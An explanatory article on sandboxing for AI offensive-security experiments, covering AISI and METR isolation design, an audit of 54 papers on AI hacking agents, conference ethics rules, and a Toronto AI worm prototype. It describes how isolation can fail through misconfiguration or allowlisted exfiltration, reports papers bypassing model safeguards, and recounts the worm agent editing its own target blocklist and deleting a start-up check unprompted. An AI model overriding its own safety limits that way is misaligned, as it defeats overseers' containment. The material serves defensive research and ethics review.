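# Sandboxing in security experiments: what isolation protects and what it leaves exposed

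## What a sandbox does and whom it protects

In computer security, a sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. This protection is called isolation. The idea is much older than today's AI. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes a definition from 2000 that gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web browser and usually had no access to the user's files or network. Another definition in the entry describes a controlled environment that blocks potentially malicious software from any system resources it isn't authorized to use.

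Researchers who build or test hacking tools rely on sandboxes for security experiments, in which they run attack software, or an AI model instructed to attack, to learn what it can do. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, date the first attempts at AI hacking to 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and describe an explosion of autonomous hacking agents in 2024 and 2025, once language models could easily operate other software. An agent is a model that chooses an action, carries it out on a computer, and reads the result before choosing the next one.

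A sandbox offers considerable protection while a security experiment runs, but none once the experiment's artefacts start to circulate. These artefacts may be code, prompts, a trained model or a written method, and anyone who gets hold of one can use it far from the laboratory. It is easy to mistake care in running the experiment for care in handling what it produced.

### Security experiments and why they need a closed environment

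The simplest common design is the capture-the-flag task. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how the attacker connects to a vulnerable server and scores by finding a string of text, the flag, that the researchers have hidden there. Ghanem works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models in Britain. Grading takes no judgement because a program only has to compare two strings, so the format appealed to evaluators with many models to test and little time.

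It is also a poor imitation of a real break-in. Ghanem says most of these tasks involve only a handful of Linux servers that can all connect to one another, with nobody watching for intruders. AISI has therefore moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used as practice targets. Its ranges mix operating systems, put firewalls between machines and include the monitoring tools a real defender would use, so that researchers can check whether the agent trips an alarm or achieves some effect beyond finding a string. Some ranges also imitate the internet. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a short official guide, mentions simulated web pages, browsers and email, and describes a range as a safe and legal place to practise. Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, but the owner of a range can permit attacks on everything in it.

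AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which announces a set of free tools for such tests, gives several reasons for isolating the test environment. The commands that run during a test come directly from the model under test, and it is hard to predict which tools the model will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue an aim that nobody gave it. AISI's main concern at the time was that an agent might damage infrastructure by accident. AISI also runs tests that measure whether an agent can escape a sandbox, and in those tests the sandbox being attacked is also the safety measure.

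A sandbox also protects the machines inside it from outside attackers. Ghanem's ranges contain off-the-shelf software without its security updates, because an agent needs something to attack. On an open network, any criminal who found those machines could take them over.

### The parts of a sandbox

The strongest common building block is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs as software on a real one. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and enforces their limits. In *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, a guide for NIST, Chandramouli (2018) calls the real machine the host and the simulated ones guests, and says the hypervisor's primary function is to keep the guests apart while they share the hardware. The hypervisor allots memory and processor time to each guest and controls which guests may use which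 devices, such as a disk or a network card. It can also create a virtual network inside a single host, so that dozens of guests can exchange traffic that never leaves the server.

AISI builds its ranges this way. Ghanem's team runs virtual machines under a hypervisor on large dedicated servers. The team considered containers, which are lighter, but rejected them because they made it hard to include systems other than Linux and to reproduce realistic monitoring.

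A container packages a program with its own files and settings but normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. It starts faster and uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, but it isolates the program less. A serious flaw in the shared kernel threatens the host and every container on it, whereas an attacker who controls a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Some intermediate designs put an extra layer between the container and the kernel. An oversight can easily leave an experiment with weaker isolation than it needs. According to *Sandbox Network Isolation*, part of the testing platform manual from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some containers at the platform's standard level run with no kernel boundary unless a researcher or the operator asks for one.

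By default, a sandbox on METR's platform can reach only the other machines in the same test and an internal service that looks up their names. Internet access is "something you opt into", and METR requires this default for hacking tests, in which the agent must not reach the public internet or the surrounding infrastructure unless the test plan explicitly includes them. Blocking traffic by default also makes mistakes easier to notice, because the test fails if a researcher forgets a setting. If the default permitted traffic, the test would still work and the mistake could go unnoticed for months.

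The targets are inside the closed environment with the attacker. AISI's manual page *Sandboxing* gives a small example whose configuration defines two machines, one for the agent's commands and another named "victim". A cyber range is the same arrangement on a larger scale.

The parts kept outside the sandbox are just as important. In Inspect, AISI's free framework for testing models, the program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. METR similarly separates a trusted process, which talks to the model, from an untrusted environment, where the model's commands run. The untrusted environment never holds the key that gives access to the model provider, so an agent that took control of every machine in its sandbox would not find the key there.

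### Three axes of isolation

AISI sorts these protections along three axes: tools, host and network. Tool isolation limits which tools the model can call, including whether it can run code at all. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping into the underlying machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems. Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for a gap on another.

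Tools need their own axis because a tool can run outside the sandbox, as Inspect's web search tool does. If a researcher cuts the sandbox off from every network, the model can still search the web, because the network restriction applies only to processes inside the container. To stop the searches, the researcher has to remove the tool.

For host isolation, the usual choice is between a container and a virtual machine. AISI's toolkit supports both, and AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. It advises against relying on a low-privilege account inside a container to restrain a hostile model, since a capable one may gain full control of the container anyway.

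Researchers can remove network isolation by accident. When a researcher supplies no configuration for a Docker container, the kind Inspect uses by default, Inspect writes one that disables networking. A configuration supplied by the researcher replaces the automatic one entirely, and Docker's own default allows outgoing connections to the internet. A researcher who only wants to give the agent more memory can therefore also give it internet access, unless they disable networking in the new configuration.

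AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, released in June 2026, sets out the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work. A model that answers written questions and runs no code needs very little containment. An agent instructed to take over a corporate network needs protection on all three axes, but this protection makes the test less realistic, because real corporate networks have internet connections and real attackers download things.

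So researchers often compromise by permitting a short list of outside destinations. METR acknowledges that no network setting on its platform stops an agent from sending data to a host on the list. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, encountered this problem in a commercial product. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a case in which a malicious file led the model to send a user's documents to an attacker's account at a permitted destination, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything that anyone can do there.

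The same engineers found that the hypervisor and other long-established components had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a filter the company had written itself. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that anyone estimating how often sandboxes fail should examine the custom parts and the configuration at least as closely as the hypervisor.

### Harm during the experiment and harm after it

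A sandbox first protects the experiment. Inspect gives each run its own sandbox so that runs do not interfere with one another, and METR lets researchers store a test's answers on a machine the agent cannot reach, so that the agent cannot copy them to raise its score. The sandbox also protects the laboratory by keeping its passwords and servers out of the agent's reach. Finally, it protects third parties, the people and organisations outside the experiment who never agreed to take part. They rarely know about the experiment, and they depend completely on the sandbox while it is under way.

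The public's exposure changes once the experiment ends. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the public's reliance on containment "during the research process" from the harm of malicious use of the published methods. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) proposes an ethics checklist for such papers that covers both harm in the laboratory and harm from running the tool in the wild. In their audit of 54 papers, Happe and Cito found that safeguards in this field commonly protect the experiment and not the public.

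Laboratory protections do not carry over when someone downloads a hacking agent, because the download does not include the laboratory's hypervisor. Even protections inside the agent may not help much if they were meant to prevent accidents. Many agents, for instance, ask a human to approve each step. Happe and colleagues call this a safety measure but not a security measure, because a malicious user can approve every attack.

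Four safeguards are available to someone who runs a security experiment, and the clearest way to define them is by what each one limits.

- **Isolation** limits where a thing runs. The agent may be as dangerous as you like, provided it stays in the sandbox.
- **Release-gating** limits who gets a thing, when and on what conditions. A laboratory might share its agent only with researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.
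- **Withholding** limits what is given out. The authors might publish their results and keep back the code, or keep back a finding altogether.
- **Capability-scoping** limits what a thing can do, wherever it runs and whoever holds it. The developers might leave out the features that would help an attack avoid detection.

The four can be used together, as Guan and colleagues did in one project. The boundaries between them can blur a little in practice. Someone who receives a program with one component missing can't tell whether the researchers built that component and kept it back, which is withholding, or never built it, which is capability-scoping.

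Capability-scoping also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Anthropic's engineers distinguish controls on a model's environment, which set a hard boundary on what it can reach, from training and filters, which shape only what it tends to do. Similarly, leaving a feature out of an artefact is a stronger control than disabling it, because somebody has to write a missing feature before anyone can use it, while a disabled one may need only a small edit. Happe and colleagues point out that open source code helps malicious users remove safeguards by showing where they are.

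### A formula for comparing the safeguards

A rough formula makes it easier to see how much each safeguard can achieve. Risk analysis commonly multiplies the chance of a failure by the damage it would do, and Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of deploying an agent into the same two components. For a security experiment the calculation has two terms, one for each stage:

**expected harm = (runs × chance of escape per run × harm per escape) + (hostile users who obtain the artefact × added chance that each succeeds × harm per success)**

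Expected harm is the average harm of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The second term includes the word "added" because some hostile users would have succeeded without the artefact, using existing tools, and the artefact is responsible only for the difference it makes.

Isolation reduces the first term by lowering the chance of escape per run. It can also lower the harm per escape, for instance when there is a second barrier or when the sandbox contains no passwords to steal. Release-gating lowers the number of hostile users who obtain the artefact. Complete withholding is meant to bring that number to zero, while partial withholding leaves it unchanged but lowers the added chance of success, since the missing pieces take skill and time to replace. Capability-scoping lowers the added chance, the harm per success or both. It can also reduce the harm per escape, because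 any dangerous feature left out of the tool is also absent during the experiment.

In this worked example, the numbers are invented and the units of harm are arbitrary. A laboratory runs its agent 1,000 times. The chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 per run and an escape does 50 units of harm, so the first term is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 50 = 5. The laboratory then publishes the agent. Twenty hostile users obtain it, which raises each user's chance of success by 0.01, and a success does 500 units of harm, so the second term is 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100. The total is 105.

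| Invented case | During the experiment | After it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Sandbox ten times better | 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Harm per success halved | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Hostile users cut from 20 to 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Artefact never leaves the laboratory | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Making the sandbox ten times better might take months of engineering and would remove about 4% of the total. Even a flawless sandbox would leave a total of 100. Reducing the number of hostile users from twenty to two would remove about 86% with no change to the sandbox.

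A sceptic could fairly object that these numbers were picked to produce this result, and other numbers would reverse it. If the chance of escape were 1 in 500, the two terms would be equal at 100 each, and if it were higher, the sandbox would be the better place to spend effort. The sandbox is also the better place for a laboratory that never releases anything, because its whole exposure is in the first term. But whatever the numbers, the quality of the sandbox does not appear in the second term, so no improvement to it can make up for a careless release.

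That last claim needs a qualification because an escape can leak the artefact, so the terms are not fully independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every escape puts a copy where 200 additional hostile users find it. Each of them adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 units of expected harm, so an escape causes 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 units and the first term rises from 5 to 105. The sandbox that was ten times better then prevents 94.5 units of expected harm instead of 4.5. This matters most for an artefact that its makers have decided to withhold, since it stays withheld only as long as the sandbox and the laboratory's other defences hold.

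Another limitation is that the formula counts only harm. The bottom row of the table has the lowest total, but in that case defenders learn nothing from the experiment. Whether to accept 15 units instead of 5 depends on how much the release helps them. For the extreme case, Happe and colleagues say that the makers of a tool should withhold it if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence. Applying this test requires estimating both effects, and the benefit to defenders is no easier to measure than the harm.

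The inputs are rarely known in any case, even the chance of escape, which seems the easiest to measure. A laboratory that has seen no escapes in 1,000 runs cannot exclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true chance of about 3 in 1,000. With that value, the first term in the example becomes 150, larger than the second. The confidence calculation also assumes that the runs are alike, so a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

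The added chance of success also changes, even when the artefact stays the same. Many hacking agents are a framework around a language model, and a user can swap in a better model. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, an agent for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), whose reported results were 16 to 25 times better with the models that arrived around November 2025. Success in a test is not the same as added success for a criminal, but if the added chance in the example rose 16-fold, the second term would go from 100 to 1,600, long after the release decision.

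Happe and colleagues call the user population of such agents indeterminate in both size and skill. A laboratory that vets each applicant at least has a list of names, while one that posts its code publicly can at best count downloads. That count can't establish the number of hostile users, because it mixes defenders with attackers and misses copies that people pass on.

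## An audit of 54 papers on AI hacking agents

Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on AI hacking agents to measure how often researchers report what they did to limit harm during and after the experiment. Of these papers, 31 acknowledge dual-use risk, meaning that a tool built for defence could also serve attackers, but only 8 describe a concrete countermeasure. Protection of the laboratory is far more common, appearing in 49 papers.

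### Choosing and scoring the papers

Happe and Cito looked for papers that mainly contribute an agent that uses a language model to choose and carry out attacks, and that report results from running it. They included agents that need a human to approve each command, since these still propose and execute attacks. They excluded benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that solve self-contained capture-the-flag puzzles. The audit therefore covers people who build hacking agents and is weak evidence about institutions like AISI that mainly test models.

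In June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Much of this field appears only as preprints, papers posted online before or without peer review, and Scopus misses many of them. Happe and Cito therefore also screened 186 later works that cite two early, much-cited papers from the first search, and added 19 papers.

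Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions. Most combine the 2026 rules of six security conferences with the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. They added one themselves, on whether authors consider how future models will change their agent's effects.

Happe coded all the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, coded the same papers from the same codebook, and both authors reviewed every conflict before settling the final code. This method is good at catching slips but less good at catching a misjudgement that Happe and both models shared, because agreement triggered no review. Happe and Cito don't report how often the codes differed.

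Five of the 54 papers come from the auditors' own research group, including one of the two papers they used to find preprints. The auditors don't seem to have scored that 2023 paper leniently. They found that it recognises dual-use risk, bypasses a model's safeguards without telling the provider, releases its code and offers defenders no advice.

| What the coders looked for | Result across 54 papers |
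|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% have a separate section, 31% have remarks elsewhere |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | 56% name two or more, 44% name one |
| Benefits and harms | 44% mention both, including 7% that weigh them and state a decision |
| Dual-use risk | 57% recognise it, including 35% that give a concrete example or impact |
| Effect of future models | 17% mention it, including 4% that expect more misuse |
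| Protection of the experiment | 91% describe a measure, including 33% that describe two or more |
| Ethics board | 1 paper mentions a screening, 9 omit a review that may have been appropriate |
| New software vulnerabilities | 1 paper found some and reported them to the vendors |
| Bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed them and none told the provider, a further 6% chose a model with weaker ones |
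| Release | 39% published code, 11% printed offensive prompts, 7% withheld or gated for security reasons, 43% said nothing |
| Advice to defenders | 7% give advice specific to AI attackers, 24% give general advice |

### Why laboratory protections stay in the laboratory

The 91% figure covers sandboxes, virtual machines, human approval of commands, and limits on targets written into the agent's prompts. All of these depend on whoever operates the agent, so none restrains a criminal who downloads it. The download may include the prompts that limit targets, but the criminal can rewrite them.

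Human approval does nothing to stop a malicious user, and Happe and colleagues doubt that it will prevent accidents for long. A user who delegates one task may set off many steps they never see, and the researchers expect companies to prefer fully autonomous tools and give up human oversight.

Sandboxes protect third parties during the experiment, but the audit also found possible gaps in that protection. In four of the nine papers that omitted an ethics review, the agent reached a dedicated practice system over the public internet. That system was a legitimate target, but an agent with internet access can attack someone else's computer by accident.

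Once an agent is in circulation, one remaining obstacle to misuse is the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring its developer uses to block harmful requests. Nine papers report bypassing them, and none mentions telling the provider, who would need to know about the weakness to fix it. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a routine by-product of their work. They conclude that defenders shouldn't count on an attacker's model refusing to help.

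### Papers that released and papers that did not

Twenty-one papers came with public code. Six more printed their offensive prompts without the full code, and Happe and Cito count these as released too, since an attacker can use the prompts in another program. Four papers withheld their code or restricted access to it for stated security reasons. The remaining 23 contain nothing about availability. Happe and Cito group them with the four, so they count 27 papers as released and 27 as not released.

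| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Withheld or silent (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise dual-use risk | 19 | 12 |
| Report a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Report a concrete countermeasure or general defensive advice | 11 | 7 |

The middle row counts four papers in each group, but for different reasons. Among the papers that withheld or were silent, the four are those that held back for security reasons, and Happe and Cito found no other concrete countermeasure in that group. Among the released papers, all four gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as traps that waste a language model's time.

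The table also doesn't strictly compare teams that chose to release their code with teams that chose to withhold it. Some of the 23 silent teams may have withheld theirs on purpose, others may never have considered releasing it, and a few may have posted it without saying so in the paper.

The released papers contain more defensive advice overall, and their authors more often recognise the risk, but the numbers are too small to show that people who release their tools think harder about the consequences. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.39 for 11 papers against 7. If the two halves were really alike, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 39% of the time. The table also gives no sign that people who released their tools were less careful.

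General advice has some value, since it usually means ordinary hardening, such as removing services that an attacker could reach. Only one paper found new vulnerabilities, so nearly all these agents use attacks that defenders already know about, and Happe and Cito accept that standard defences would help against them. If general advice counts as a countermeasure, a third of the papers include one and the gap shrinks to about 2:1.

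### How much of the gap survives

The audit measures what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could have warned a vendor or withheld a dangerous component, then left this out of the paper because of a tight page limit. Happe and Cito make this point themselves and describe a missing item as a reporting gap, "not an accusation".

The audit's definition of a concrete countermeasure is also narrow. A paper qualifies only if its team reported a vulnerability or safeguard bypass to those responsible, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Three papers mention warning a model provider about dangerous capabilities, which alone earns no credit. None of the eleven dimensions covers capability-scoping, so a team would get no credit for deliberately leaving a dangerous feature out of its agent. Guan and colleagues' paper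 on computer worms describes all four kinds of safeguard but would get only partial credit for its fuller reporting.

Sampling error can't explain the main result. If the 54 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a concrete countermeasure would be about 8% to 27%, far below the 57% that recognise the risk.

Happe and Cito also made the most charitable count they could defend. They counted general advice as a countermeasure and assumed that all 23 silent teams had withheld their code to prevent misuse. All 27 papers that withheld code then have a countermeasure, as do 11 of those that released it, for a total of 38. They also assumed that anyone who protected their laboratory had dual-use risk in mind, which raises the number of papers recognising that risk from 31 to 52. The ratio becomes 52 to 38, or 1.37:1.

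The assumption about awareness widens the gap by counting more authors as aware. Without it, only 31 papers would count as recognising the risk, fewer than the 38 that have a countermeasure. Comparing these totals isn't very informative, since they describe different sets of papers.

Of the 31 papers that recognise that criminals might use the work, 12 withheld their material or did not say whether they released it. The other 19 released something, and 11 of those offer at least general advice. The remaining eight released code or prompts and reported no countermeasure. Another eight papers released material without recognising the risk or reporting a countermeasure, which brings the total to 16 of the 54, or 30%. This is a smaller problem than the 4:1 ratio suggests, but it is better established, because the total stays the same even if every paper that was silent about release withheld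 its material.

### What six conferences required in 2026

Academic conferences have some power over this because they decide which papers to accept. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet them. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference requires an item only for certain papers or merely encourages it.

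| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | required | required | conditional | conditional | – | – |
| Stakeholder analysis | required | – | conditional | – | – | – |
| Benefits and harms | required | conditional | conditional | required | required | – |
| Mitigations | required | conditional | conditional | conditional | – | – |
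| Dual use or misuse | conditional | – | conditional | – | – | – |
| Ethics board review | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional | – | – |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional | – | – |

The most demanding rules are in USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026). Every paper needs an ethics appendix of up to a page. By default, authors must consider everyone the research may affect, including society at large, and describe the harms they mitigated and those they did not. They must also explain their decisions to do the research and to publish it. Approval from a university ethics board is no substitute. The organisers can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

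The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required a separate ethics section in 2026, but authors who saw no ethical issues could write "None". The symposium has a committee that examines papers flagged by reviewers and can recommend rejection. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS requires an appendix only if a paper raises potential ethical concerns, and follows USENIX's policy for the details. Happe and Cito report that NDSS expects authors to anticipate the negative consequences of both the research and its publication. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

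Most of the audited papers predate these rules, and most would have broken them. Only 37% have the separate section that two of the conferences require in every paper, and only 7% weigh harms against benefits and state a decision.

### Why the rules may not close the gap

Happe and Cito doubt that compliance would change much. Authors can meet most of the requirements by discussing stakeholders and possible harms, and many already do this without reporting a countermeasure. The conditional items rarely apply to this kind of work. Testing an agent on an isolated laboratory network involves no human participants, so it usually triggers no ethics review, and an agent that repeats known attacks finds no new vulnerability to report. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders.

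The audit's data give the rules some support. Among papers that recognise dual-use risk, 52% offer at least general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the rest (p = 0.001). For concrete countermeasures, the shares are 23% and 4%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Writing about misuse may prompt authors to do a little more about it. But it may be that conscientious authors do both, in which case forcing the others to write an appendix would achieve less.

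Other researchers also worry about paperwork. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 members of the security research community, half of them senior figures. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with researchers asking a language model to write their ethics sections. When USENIX Security made the section compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The organisers were willing to enforce a formal requirement, but checking for a missing section is much easier than judging whether a countermeasure would work.

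The rules also apply to only a small part of this literature. Of the 35 papers from the Scopus search, two appeared at any of the six conferences, one at USENIX Security and one at AsiaCCS. The other 33 appeared in journals or at other conferences, and the preprints didn't need a conference's permission to circulate.

USENIX's rules on sharing code may do more than its ethics rules to get researchers to say whether they are releasing their code. In 2026 authors had to provide their artefacts with the submission and make them public on acceptance, or explain why they couldn't. USENIX warned that it would reject accepted papers if authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason. Its examples of possible exceptions include zero-day exploits, meaning attack code for software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Researchers disagree about whether attack tools should be open by default,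 and this rule requires teams to justify withholding them. It would at least have required a stated position on release in the 23 papers that gave none.

The two conferences with the firmest requirements are changing them in different ways for 2027. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, and keeps the artefact appendix compulsory. Reviewers will still assess ethics, but USENIX expects established kinds of research to need only limited analysis. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now asks authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, to discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. This fills a gap in its 2026 rules, but it again asks only for discussion.

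### A checklist for authors

Happe and Cito end with a checklist of their own. It has a general part for every paper on offensive agents:

- Include a separate, titled ethics section.
- Identify several stakeholders and explain how the work affects them.
- Weigh benefits against harms, and state why the research went ahead and why it was published.
- Mitigate the harms, or list those that remain, both in the laboratory and in the wild.
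- Describe concrete misuse scenarios and their impact.
- Explain how better models could change this analysis.

Other items depend on the experiment. Authors should involve an ethics board if the work includes human participants or third-party systems, even with consent, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet. They should report any new vulnerabilities to the vendors and any safeguard bypasses to the model provider. They should also tell defenders how to protect themselves against the tool.

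The item on future models is the most distinctive. USENIX's 2026 rules already covered the effects of publication "now and in the future", but did not mention improvements in models. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledge that better models could increase misuse.

The checklist has no separate item on who may obtain the code and on what conditions, although Happe and Cito want conferences to ask exactly that. An author could complete every item and still post the agent publicly without explaining why they chose open release over gated access.

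## The Toronto worm and its four safeguards

In June 2026, a team led by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto announced a computer worm that uses AI to work out its attacks. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Guan and colleagues built the worm as a prototype, tested it on a closed network, and described it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They also explained who could have the code and on what terms. In Happe and Cito's audit, 23 of the 54 papers omit this information. The project used all four kinds of safeguard, so it helps show what the other three add to a sandbox.

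### A worm that plans its own attacks

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, relied on a single flaw in Windows, and installing the update for that flaw stopped it. Papernot's team asked whether a worm could use a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack to suit it, and whether a small model would be enough. Public debate had focused on the largest models, and earlier evaluators had mostly dismissed small ones as too weak to be a serious threat.

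The team chose an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download, run and alter. It fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. They used the model without retraining it and added software that divided the work into small steps, kept notes and supplied relevant facts when they were needed. An infected machine with a suitable GPU could run its own copy of the model, and weaker machines such as cameras and printers could send their queries to it. The victims' machines would therefore supply the computing power for each new infection, at no cost to the attacker.

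The test network, called FakeCorp, had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The team planted at least one weakness in each, such as outdated software, a bad setting or a reused password. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a separate machine and left it alone for seven days.

| Stage | Average machines per run | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
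|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted flaw | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The worm took over 73.8% of the machines where it had already identified the flaw.

Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded. The others usually failed because the model had the right idea but made a mistake in the code. The worm made up for this by having its copies keep returning to machines where earlier attacks had failed. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. In practice, some machines were much harder to compromise than others. Across the runs, all 15 attempts on one machine succeeded, but only 1 of 54 did on another.

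Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use newly published warnings gives defenders less time to install updates, and many are already slow to install them. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw whose fix had been available for months.

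### A network with no defenders

FakeCorp was an easy target because every machine was vulnerable and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus or intrusion detection software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the experiment doesn't measure how well the worm would find scattered targets in a well-defended network.

Whether a worm spreads could depend heavily on the share of machines that are vulnerable. A worm keeps spreading only if each infected machine infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it up. Suppose each copy has time to attack ten machines and succeeds against 44% of the vulnerable ones. If all ten are vulnerable, it infects 4.4 machines on average and the worm spreads quickly. If only one machine in twenty is vulnerable, it infects 0.22 and the outbreak dies out. The ten attacks are an invented figure, but with any other figure the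 lower share would still cut infections by a factor of twenty.

An average can also mislead when machines differ, as they did in FakeCorp, where only five were meant to have GPUs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical outbreak among two classes of AI agents. Neither class could sustain the outbreak alone, but infections passing between them raise the combined reproduction number to 1.092, just enough for it to keep growing.

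Real networks also have people and software watching them. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, says AI systems tend to be clumsy and "do weird stuff", which can set off alarms. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, which covers a separate experiment, point out that copying a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. The Toronto model is smaller, though still sizable. Matsuoka thinks the worm is stronger evidence that such software can adapt than that it can avoid detection.

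The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests on a separate test. The team had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs all the copies shared a central pool of them. To test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine, the team gave it administrator access to machines with real GPUs. The worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. No single run combined this step with a week of spreading, so a real worm may spread more slowly than the published times, which were already slow for a worm at about five days to reach half the network.

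Another disagreement concerns what makes a worm catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. Both worms used attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, which worked against very widely used software and required no action from the victim. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to another disaster is the difficulty of developing such tools. The Toronto worm had no such tools and relied on many ordinary weaknesses. The FakeCorp experiment can't show how far a worm could spread through ordinary weaknesses alone, because the team put such a weakness on every machine.

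### Containment outside the agent's reach

A worm raises the harm per escape in the formula for expected harm, since one copy outside the laboratory could become thousands. It is also difficult to contain, because each successful attack gives the agent full control of a virtual machine, including the ability to switch off any protection installed there. Guan and colleagues therefore made it a rule to enforce containment only from places the agent could not reach. In their laboratory, these were the hypervisor's host and its supporting servers, and they never ran the agent directly on the host.

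They saw the reason for the rule during the experiments. The worm's code included a list of machines it must not attack, and several times the agent edited the list to remove its next target. On other occasions, a faulty start-up check kept new copies from running, and the agent that had made those copies deleted the check. Nobody had told it to do either. The agent could change both of these protections, but the outer layers held each time.

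There were four of these outer layers:

1. **A traffic filter.** The host blocks everything that tries to leave a virtual machine unless the team has explicitly allowed it.
2. **An imitation of the internet.** The worm has to install supporting software on each machine it captures, so it would often stall on a network with no downloads. A server answers its download requests from packages that the team stored beforehand, and returns an error for anything else.
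3. **A block on the laboratory's own servers.** The team also cut off outgoing internet connections from the machines that run the experiment, in case a request slipped through or a server passed one on.
4. **A launch permit.** Before it starts work, each copy must obtain permission from a service on the host, which checks that the request comes from inside the test network. If a researcher started the worm on a laptop by mistake, it would get no permit and would shut down.

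A separate program monitors the rules behind these layers and stops issuing permits if any of them has changed. Another restores damaged settings automatically.

The imitation internet is a good way to reconcile safety with realism, because the worm could behave as though it were online while its requests stayed inside the laboratory. However, the worm could download only what the team had thought to store.

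The launch permit has a much narrower purpose than the other layers. Guan and colleagues call it a protection against accidents rather than a security barrier, because anyone with the source code, including someone who stole it, could remove the permit.

The team applied the same rule to their measurements. Because the agent could rewrite its own code, they checked its logs by inspecting the machines from outside after each experiment, and reported the results where the logs and inspections agreed.

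### Remaining risks and human mistakes

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown flaw in the hypervisor could have let the worm out. Their hypervisor gave an attacker more to probe than the stripped-down versions that cloud companies use for untrusted customers, but they could not use one of those because the experiment needed Windows machines and GPUs. Connecting a GPU directly to a virtual machine weakens the barrier further, and the network for managing the servers was another possible target. They argue that escaping by any of these routes would have required zero-days in well-maintained systems, whereas the worm had shown skill only with known flaws.

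A review after the experiments also found that one firewall rule was too loose. It could have let a virtual machine send limited one-way messages to the host, but not establish a normal connection. Guan and colleagues rate the problem as low severity and recommend a stricter rule for future work.

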